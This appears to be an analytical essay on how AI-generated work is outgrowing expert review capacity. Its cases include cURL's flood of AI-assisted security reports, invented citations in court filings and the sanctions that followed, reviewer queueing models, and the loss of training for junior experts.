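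Open-source maintainers review work from strangers, often without pay. The best-documented case is cURL, a tool for transferring data over the internet that has many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly writes about the security reports that outsiders send. Each report claims that the code has a flaw an attacker could exploit, and the maintainers have to check whether it does.

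In September 2025, the curl project received three or four reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). One assessment could take from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person.

The project paid a bounty for real flaws, which gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk by Stenberg, examines one report that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session. Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the open-source news site LWN. Banned reporters could return under new names, and public shaming helped only a little. The project closed the bounty at the end of January 2026.

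In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that fabricated reports have been practically gone since the spring, and that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports. Even so, by May reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had begun to worry. For about a week in October, the project received roughly ten reports a day, according to his weekly newsletter of October 24, 2026.

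Stenberg notes in a talk that good reports, like good legal briefs, take longer to check than bad ones. So as AI improved, cURL's maintainers received more reports, and each one took longer to check.

In November, the curl maintainers received a single email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. It came from a scanning service that Anthropic runs and that they had asked to join. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

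Of the 45 items on the list, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, which is good by most standards. But the maintainers had to examine all 45 to find the five that mattered for security and the one that was dangerous to follow. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still unresolved when Stenberg described the episode.

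Maintainers cannot ignore such reports, because a real flaw puts users at risk whoever or whatever found it. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, adds that if the project refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. Some maintainers also sell support for cURL, so they have customers to protect and are paid for part of their work. But the companies and researchers who generate the reports decide how much work the maintainers have.

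Since late October, the project has handled all but the most serious reports in public so outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this spreads the work without reducing the amount per report. After a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, the project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg writes in the newsletter that he suspects some contributors do not understand the changes their agents wrote.

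### Whether experts took on the work or companies dropped it

The cURL case fits the view that AI has moved work from authors to experts. Someone can now produce a report with a prompt or two, and a handful of experienced people then spend days dealing with it.

The company with the mandate in effect gave up part of the human checking. Its reviewers used to comment on 39 of every 100 pull requests. To maintain that share as the number of pull requests grew, they would have had to comment on about 121 for every 100 the company used to handle, but they commented on only 65. Even with 50% more reviewers, each would have had to comment on twice as many changes as before. The company let the share fall instead, and AI reviewers filled some of the gap.

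That may have been reasonable. Many changes are too trivial to justify a human review, and some of the skipped reviews may have been formalities. If the AI reviewers caught most of what the engineers would have caught, the company lost little. But it had no measure of the errors that got through, and its target rewarded skipping reviews, because a merged pull request counted whether or not an engineer had read it.

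Many of the developers in the survey were both more tired and less thorough than before, which means the experts were putting in more effort while giving each line of code less scrutiny.

Whether reviewers do a check seems to depend on who complains when they skip it. If cURL's maintainers dismiss a valid report, the reporter protests and may appeal. But when an engineer approves a pull request without reading it, the author gets what they wanted, and anyone later harmed by an error is unlikely to trace it to the missing review. A company could measure what it loses by skipping reviews by having senior engineers fully review a random sample of silently approved and unreviewed changes and counting the serious faults they find.

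## Legal drafting: who pays when nobody checked

A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it may well have to answer for the result, while an engineer who approves a code change unread seldom does. The signature shows who was responsible for the brief, and the opposing side gains by exposing any mistake. Patients can also sue over a wrong medical note, but judges describe false citations in public rulings, so it is easier in law than in medicine or software to trace who was held responsible for a missing check.

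### What a signature promises

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every filing. The signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports the legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. The rule long predates AI drafting and applies whether a person or an AI wrote the text. A judge can sanction a signer who breaks it, and normally holds the signer's firm responsible too.

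In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists these duties as competence, confidentiality, communication and candour. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the amount of checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task, and managing lawyers must set clear policies for their firms.

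*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists five options for a lawyer when checking AI output is expensive: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for parts that are easy to verify, verify everything even if that means redoing the work, or verify what they can and accept the risk on the rest. Some of these choices still leave the lawyer open to liability, and relying on the output without any review breaches the lawyer's duty.

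Some courts now require signers to vouch explicitly for the citations in their filings. Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court, lawyer or not, certifies that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, also barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure rules, which varied from place to place.

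Florida's new promise about citations is stricter than the older promises beside it. Signers vouch for the "good grounds" of a filing only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the promise about citations has no such limit. Under a literal reading, a lawyer who cites an invented case still breaks the rule even if they sincerely believe the case is real, though the judge can choose not to punish them. The rule itself does not mention AI, so a lawyer who copies a false citation from an old brief would break it too.

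Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed a similar duty, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it.

### Three checks on one citation

| Question | How to check | Can a program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look it up in a legal database | Yes |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Compare it with the decision | Yes, if it has the full text |
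| Does the case support the argument? | Read the decision | Only in part |

Looking up a citation doesn't always expose an invented case, because the case may carry the volume and page number of a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at that location. A program therefore has to match the name as well as the number. It also needs access to the decisions, and the most complete collections require a subscription.

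Whether a case supports an argument depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings, according to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026). Matching words is not enough, because a decision may contain a sentence word for word but only as a summary of the losing side's argument. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking a legal database's AI tool whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence. The tool may describe the courts as split and cite a real case but misstate its contents, an error that would be missed by a lookup that only confirms the case exists.

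AI systems can attempt all three checks, but they raise many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55%. Together, these figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were wrong. It took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and every model had trouble with subtle errors. A lawyer using GPT-5 this way would have spent much of the time ruling out false alarms, though newer models may do better.

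The best-known error rates for legal research tools come from a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading information on 17% of queries, and Westlaw's tool did so on a third. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or falsely claimed that a source supported it. The figures therefore include misread cases as well as invented ones, and looking up whether a cited case exists would catch only some of the errors.

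Those tools are now old, and the newer evidence is mixed. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI, compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 research questions. The products were accurate on 79–81% and the lawyers on 71%, according to figures on the legal website Xira. But the leading legal research companies did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. On longer assignments, the best model in an October 2026 test fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Invented citations have not declined steadily either. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

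### From *Mata* to more than 2,000 rulings

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made their position worse by standing by the cases in their brief after the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned them. They submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and, besides the $5,000 fine, ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

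Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such rulings from around the world in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 1,455 by May 17, 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that by October it held 2,203, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12 and counted 1,492 US entries out of 2,184. Of the US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

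It is hard for people without a lawyer to check what a chatbot tells them about the law. They may be able to find out whether a case exists, but reading it correctly takes training. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit users' accounts of using AI for a legal problem. A minority compared several models or asked other users, but most accounts mentioned no check, though some of these people may have checked without saying so.

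Lack of training or money cannot explain the failure at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm. In April 2026, it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings that misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited cases incorrectly. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. In an April 18 letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich apologized and confirmed that they included AI hallucinations. The list of errors ran to three pages, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

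Dietderich also wrote in the letter that the firm had "comprehensive policies and training requirements", according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Such policies do not show whether anyone checked the motion before the deadline. After the errors were discovered, the firm reviewed all its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI, Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports. The firm therefore had the staff for a thorough check, but did one only after an opponent had complained. The motion also sought some relief *ex parte*, meaning before the court heard the other side. If the judge had granted that relief at once, nobody with a reason to look for errors would have read the motion first.

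### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of rulings depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, how many of those still contain a false citation, how often somebody notices, and how often a judge then writes about it. Entries involving US lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If four times as many filings had involved AI, people had become twice as likely to notice a false citation, and judges had become twice as likely to write about it, the count would have risen sixteenfold without any lawyer becoming less careful.

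The entries also differ widely in seriousness. Some record only a warning, and a few concern AI use that the court never confirmed. One entry can cover a single bad quotation or dozens of invented cases. A lawyer may not have asked AI for research at all. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) found the proofreading tool Grammarly among the products involved.

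Invented cases are probably overrepresented in the database because they are the easiest errors to prove. A judge who cannot find a case anywhere has strong evidence against the person who cited it. But if a real case only loosely supports an argument, the lawyer can defend the citation as a matter of interpretation. Contracts and letters of advice seldom come before a judge, so the database provides almost no information about errors in them.

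Errors can also go unnoticed in court when there is no opponent. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt collection in Los Angeles, where only 6% of defendants respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, and a court attorney has an average of four minutes to check the request against more than a dozen requirements. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, though six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The study does not attribute these defects to AI, but they show how little protection a court offers when only its staff check the requests.

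To estimate the true error rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including citations nobody had challenged.

### Who pays

When a lawyer files unchecked AI citations, the opposing lawyers are often the first to lose time on them. A real case takes seconds to look up, but failing to find one does not prove that it is fake, so a careful lawyer tries other spellings, courts and databases before accusing a colleague of inventing it. Courts sometimes order the lawyer responsible to compensate the other side for this time. A judge in New York ordered one to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Those lawyers had already tried to collect the money directly and got what the judge called the "runaround".

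Most opponents probably recover nothing. Vaquill found an amount above $1 in only 158 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers. The median of those amounts was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204 in an Oregon case. These amounts include fines, which do not compensate opponents.

Judges and their clerks have to look for the missing cases too, then hold hearings and decide on sanctions. Other litigants wait while they do this. The companies that publish court decisions also have extra work. In *Mata*, the judge attached one of the fake opinions to the ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis added its text to their collections, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days. By June 2026, Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions that discuss invented or unverifiable citations.

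Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. The New York judge ended the case as a sanction, so the client's claims or defences no longer mattered. In Massachusetts, a judge removed the plaintiffs' lawyer from an insurance dispute, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, so the plaintiffs had to continue without the person who knew their case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing with police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. None of the three citation checks would catch that, because it requires comparing the brief with the trial record.

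An invented case does the most damage when a judge relies on it, because the order binds the parties until someone overturns it, and the losing side has to pay for the appeal. Judges in some courts ask the winning side to draft the order, and then sign it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on two cases that did not exist. The same year, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings containing errors from their staff's use of AI.

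### Does checking cancel the benefit?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible value for lawyers once they do all the checking that their duties require. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, gives a short version in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows:

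1. An AI model does not understand whether its statements are true, so it makes mistakes.
2. Nobody can see how it reached an answer, so the lawyer cannot judge the answer by its reasoning.
3. Lawyers must be honest and must not mislead the court, so they have to verify everything the model produces.
4. The value of the tool is what it saves minus the cost of verification.
5. The more lawyers trust AI, the more costly its mistakes become, so any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify.

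The second premise matters less when a tool links to its sources, because a lawyer who can read the cited decision does not need to know how the model found it.

The fourth is a sensible definition, but it is easy to misapply. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that lawyers have always had to verify the work of junior colleagues and experts. A lawyer who needs ten cases for a brief should read all ten, whoever found them. In the break-even formula, that reading is part of both unaided work and checking, so only the extra checking counts against AI. A lawyer commenting on the critique replied that conventional research leads to real cases, whereas AI can send someone looking for a case that never existed. The lawyer added that AI also leaves things out, which checking citations will not reveal.

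The fifth premise is the weakest, because the best checking time grows more slowly than the stakes. In the invented visit-note example, making a missed error about 17 times as harmful justified less than four times as much checking. A lawyer has less freedom than that example assumes, since the duty to verify covers every citation even when another minute of checking isn't worth the time. But the minimum checking this duty requires grows with the number of citations, not with the time AI saves. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) gives a more defensible version of the paradox, in which verification is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

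Yuvaraj presents the paradox as a hypothesis, which controlled trials partly test. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that law students worked much faster with GPT-4, but that the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave six assignments to 127 law students and compared unaided work with work done with OpenAI's o1-preview or Vincent AI, a tool that draws its answers from legal sources. Both tools improved quality on four assignments. Vincent AI cut the time taken by 14–37% on five of the six, and o1-preview by 12–28%, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). The students' work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI, the latter about as many as without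 AI.

The Vincent AI result is good evidence against the paradox, because students saved time without letting through more invented material. But the result is based on very few errors, and the trial's evidence was mixed on whether either tool made the work more accurate overall.

In the default judgment study, Worledge and colleagues tested an AI tool that checks requests against the legal requirements and links each recommendation to a passage in the case files. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review requests with or without it. Students with the tool spent 25.9% less time on each requirement and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The table shows how many defective cases the students caught, calculated from the published percentages.

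| Effect of the defect | Defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out a judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Reduces the amount owed | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Requires an amended complaint | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The tool helped most when students had to find a fact in a long file, such as the date of the last payment. For that requirement, they made 47% fewer errors in 34% less time. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and the gains on that task could have been due to chance. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes but followed some that they would probably have avoided without it. In the *HoT* experiment, highlighted answers made readers miss more errors. The tool's links may have worked better than those highlights because they led to the original documents.

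These trials contradict the claim that checking usually cancels the benefit, at least for assignments like the ones they tested, but they don't settle the matter for court filings. The participants were students, who had no licence to lose, and in the drafting trials they could check as little as they liked. A lawyer who reads every cited case before signing might save much less. A trial could measure this by requiring practising lawyers to complete all three checks in both the AI group and the unaided group.

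### Do sanctions make lawyers check?

After *Mata*, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. By 2025, he was calling that assumption naive. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson likewise found that filings with invented citations kept increasing despite predictions that sanctions would deter them. The increase shows that sanctions have not been enough, but AI use grew as well, and there might have been even more such filings without them.

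The typical fine gives a lawyer little financial reason to check. Suppose reading all the cases in a brief takes three hours, worth $900. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and somebody notices half of these, a lawyer who skips the check gets caught 2.5% of the time. The penalty would have to be $36,000 to make checking worthwhile. A $3,000 fine is a twelfth of that, and many lawyers who get caught pay no fine. As with bonuses for reviewers, the required penalty rises as AI improves.

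Damage to a lawyer's reputation can exceed the fine, and suspension can cost months of income. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. However, Vaquill found professional sanctions in only 116 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers. People representing themselves have no licence to lose, and they account for most of the US cases.

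Judges also punish what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Leniency for a quick confession makes sense, because the confession spares the other side further searching, but it also lowers the expected penalty for not checking.

A similar problem arises when several lawyers share responsibility for a filing. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two of them, at $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third lawyer, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility. Sparing that lawyer seems fair, but it gives other local counsel less reason to refuse a brief that arrives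 too late to check.

Finding an invented citation may do more to make people check than reading about other people's fines. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. It could also be that they came across them because they checked more.

Sanctions probably encourage lawyers to check that a cited case exists more than they encourage them to read it carefully. Checking takes little effort and prevents the error that judges can most easily prove, which is citing an invented case. Charlotin's database records the type of error in each case, so researchers could test this by tracking each type over time. If invented cases became rarer while misrepresented ones kept increasing, lawyers would be checking that cases exist but still not reading them.

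## What happens when output outgrows the supply of qualified reviewers

When AI lets people produce more work than experts have time to check, some of the work has to wait or go out with too little checking, however conscientious the experts are. A fine may make a lawyer more willing to check a brief, but it doesn't give the lawyer more time to do it.

### Load and capacity

*Flow-by-Flow* describes the limit with an inequality. Supervisory load is the number of items that need review in a period, N, multiplied by the time it takes to check each one, v. Proper review is possible only if N·v is no greater than *review capacity*, the time reviewers have in that period to check at the required depth. Ten reviewers who each have six hours a day for checking can handle 120 items that take half an hour each. If 150 arrive each day, the reviewers are 15 hours short daily.

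AI can raise N quickly wherever anyone is free to submit work. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that scientists who adopted language models increased their preprint output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Hospitals are less exposed because the number of visit notes and X-rays depends mainly on the number of patients.

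More accurate work does not necessarily make up for higher volume. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. If the agency used to approve 1,000 products a year, including 20 harmful ones, it now approves 3,000, including 30 harmful ones.

Whether the public is worse off depends on the other products. If they include 2,000 additional useful medicines, the benefit could easily outweigh the harm from ten additional harmful approvals. The paper argues that the absolute number of failures is what matters when errors do severe harm, but patients and regulators often accept some extra harm for a large enough benefit. The example is more worrying when the extra items are worth little. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, cites a roughly 47-fold increase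 in papers that test a single statistical association in NHANES, a health database. Many of these papers repeat each other, but each takes up reviewers' time.

Better drafts reduce checking time only a little. In the invented visit-note example, when a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, halving the share of faulty drafts shortens the best check from about 7.5 minutes to 6.2. Checking three times as many notes would still take about two and a half times as long. Experts also have to act on what they accept. cURL's maintainers had more to repair after receiving a list of mostly real faults than they would have had after a list of false alarms.

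### A queue for one reviewer

Reviewers can fall behind well before load reaches capacity, because work arrives unevenly. Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 items a day on average, items arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, an item takes an average of 1/(capacity − arrivals) days from arrival to completion, with capacity and arrivals both measured in items per day.

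| Items arriving per day | Average time per item | Average number of unfinished items |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | Grows without end | Grows by 2 a day |

For a reviewer who can check 10 items a day, an increase from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but quadruples the average time from an item's arrival to its completed review. If items arrived at regular intervals and all took the same time to check, none would have to wait at either rate. Delays build up because a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no slack to catch up after a bad day. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog reaches 500 items after a working year of 250 days, and a new item waits ten weeks for review.

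### Ways out of a backlog

When an office has more output than its qualified reviewers can check, it can let work wait, hire more reviewers, check each item less thoroughly, check fewer items, automate some of the checking, or refuse work.

Waiting works only if the surge is temporary. If a reviewer can check 10 items a day, and 12 arrive each day for 50 days before the rate returns to 8, the reviewer needs another 50 days to clear the backlog.

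Hiring works well at first. A second reviewer who shares the queue would cut the average time per item to about 1.25 working hours, assuming an eight-hour day. But *Flow-by-Flow* proves that if load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, load eventually overtakes capacity. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. To keep up by hiring alone, the office would have to expand its staff by 30% every year. No field grows at 30% forever, so collapse isn't inevitable, but the result is a warning about the next several years.

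Offices that cannot hire reviewers fast enough tend to check less. Suppose one item in ten contains a serious error, and a full check takes 48 minutes and finds 80% of the errors. To get through 12 items a day in the time 8 used to take, the reviewer can cut every check to 34 minutes, or check eight items fully and approve the other four unread. The table shows the estimated results over 100 working days, based on Lijo's search curve.

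| Way of working | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 items a day, full check | 64 | 16 |
| 12 items a day, shorter check of each | 82 | 38 |
| 12 items a day, full check of 8 | 64 | 56 |

Shortening checks misses fewer errors than skipping some of them, because reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes of a check. A reviewer who could pick out the four safest items each day might do better by skipping those. Skipping is also harder for a manager to notice. The reviewer still finds 64 errors, so the office's records look unchanged even though the number of missed errors has risen 3.5 times.

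The software company whose volume grew 3.1 times approved more changes without comment and left more without any human review. According to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, when a promotion left patent examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Sampling and AI review can reduce the work for human reviewers, but they let some errors through. Refusing work keeps reviews thorough but shuts people out. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a similar limit, combined with a cap on total review time. Anyone who wants to submit more, or to submit something unusually long and complex, would have to wait in person. In the paper's example, a submission eight times as demanding as the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. The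 paper proposes waiting instead of a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude almost everyone else.

In the paper's simulation, this design delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and better tools alone. The simulation's inputs are assumptions, however, and most of the advantage disappears if submitters learn to evade the complexity score within about six years. Waiting in person would be hardest on people who are disabled or live far away. Courts could hardly adopt such limits, since access to a court is a right.

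### The incentive to release unchecked work

A company that uses AI for its own products can decide how much of the output to check. Catalini and colleagues model this decision by assigning each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the expert's wage times the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience.

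A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, but finding out whether a start-up was a good investment can take years. This delay adds to the cost of checking, even if the review itself took an hour, because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost by helping an expert foresee the outcome, unless the expert's higher wage outweighs the saving.

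In the model, a company automates a task when AI is cheaper than a worker, and checks the output when checking costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. Suppose AI is cheaper for 40% of tasks, and checking is affordable for half of all tasks, whether they are easy or hard to automate. The company then uses unchecked AI output for 20% of its tasks. If computing power doubles, AI becomes cheaper for 80% of tasks and the unchecked share rises to 40%, even though the company is still willing to spend as much on safety.

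A company that checks less output keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the harm. Checking also produces tests and knowledge of failures that competitors can use, so each company does less of it than would be best for all of them. Companies would be willing to spend more on checking if they had to pay for the harm.

Cao applies similar reasoning to editors, buyers and others who judge work. They inspect work closely only if doing so costs less than the inspection's reliability multiplied by the value of telling careful work from low-effort imitation. If telling them apart is worth $50 and an inspection is 80% reliable, the inspection is worth paying up to $40 for. If fluent AI text reduces the reliability to 40%, the limit falls to $20, so evaluators stop inspecting closely as the task becomes harder. People who spent years learning their field then earn no more than people who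 submit AI output, and some of those trained people leave.

Cao thinks that checking remains intact in clinical medicine and that sanctions maintain it in law. Both judgements look too optimistic, because physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies in the patient message experiment and false citations have kept reaching the courts. People have a reason to check when the stakes are high, but they can still lack the time or ability to do it.

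Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical and has no measured values. They take wages, the safety budget and the growth of computing power as given. They also class each task as either verifiable or not, whereas reviewers under pressure often do check the work, but too briefly. Their conclusions depend most on the assumption that checking can't become much cheaper because it requires human time and experience.

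### Whether checking can become much cheaper

Checking already takes less work in some of the four fields. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Law students with a tool that linked to the case files reviewed default judgment requests more accurately and 26% faster. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools can let people verify more kinds of work. They also point out that people can safely use an AI-generated mathematical proof without knowing how the AI found it, if the proof is easy to check.

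*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how companies divide work among AI agents and suppliers, suggests asking why a given check is expensive. If it is expensive only because nobody has invested in tools for it, the cost should fall once somebody does. If the check requires professional judgement or knowledge of the customer's situation, tools will help less. Ma notes that authors can also make checking easier for every later reader by structuring their arguments more clearly.

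The assumption that checking can't get much cheaper is therefore too strong. But the model's main conclusion depends only on a weaker claim, that the cost per item falls more slowly than the number of items grows. If volume grows 30% a year, that growth cancels out a one-off saving of 26% in about 14 months, and a saving of 44% in a little over two years. To hold the load steady, the cost per item would have to fall 23% every year.

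Mechanical checks can save much more of reviewers' time at once, as proof checkers have done in mathematics, but reviewers must still check whatever requires judgement. If a mechanical check did half of the reviewers' work, output growing 30% a year would fill the freed time in 2.6 years.

Tools that speed up reading also cannot shorten the wait for slow outcomes, such as the two years of follow-up in the Swedish mammography trial. The model is most convincing for work like this, where mistakes take years to show, and least convincing for work that can be tested quickly and completely.

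### Where future reviewers come from

Hiring more reviewers works only if enough qualified people exist. Training a radiologist or a senior engineer takes years, and much of that training is routine work that AI can now do. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "missing junior loop". In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini says this route to expertise is breaking down.

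In their simplified equation, a profession's stock of experience grows through hands-on work and deliberate practice, and a fixed share of it disappears each year. If hands-on work adds 5 units a year and 5% of the stock disappears, the stock settles at 100 units. If AI then takes over 60% of the work, the stock declines towards 40, and checking eventually costs 2.5 times as much at constant wages. But after ten years the stock is still at about 76, so employers who stop training beginners may notice little for a long time.

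The equation leaves out what people learn by checking, such as the knowledge of a codebase that engineers gain from reviews. If checking the automated work taught people half as much as doing it, the stock would settle at 70 instead of 40. The severity of the problem therefore depends on whether beginners still get jobs and how much they learn when AI does part of the work.

### Jobs for beginners

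The best evidence on jobs comes from US payroll records covering millions of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The same researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), explains where the figure comes from. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. It widened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly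 to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

Other causes may account for part of the gap. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) finds that high interest rates, a common explanation for weak hiring, do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell more than other hiring. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the pattern as suggestive and do not claim that AI caused it.

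AI probably explains some of the decline, but these figures are a poor measure of the future supply of expert reviewers. At 25, most American physicians and lawyers are still studying or have only just qualified, so the figures are of little use for medicine and law. They are more relevant to software, where people often start work straight after a first degree. Cao cites a count in which large technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023.

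### Skill after working with AI

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. According to Sánchez, they followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to point out suspicious growths, and looked only at procedures done without the software. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

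The study had no random assignment, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, so the software may not have caused the drop of a fifth within months. The drop would be alarming if it did. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

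| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

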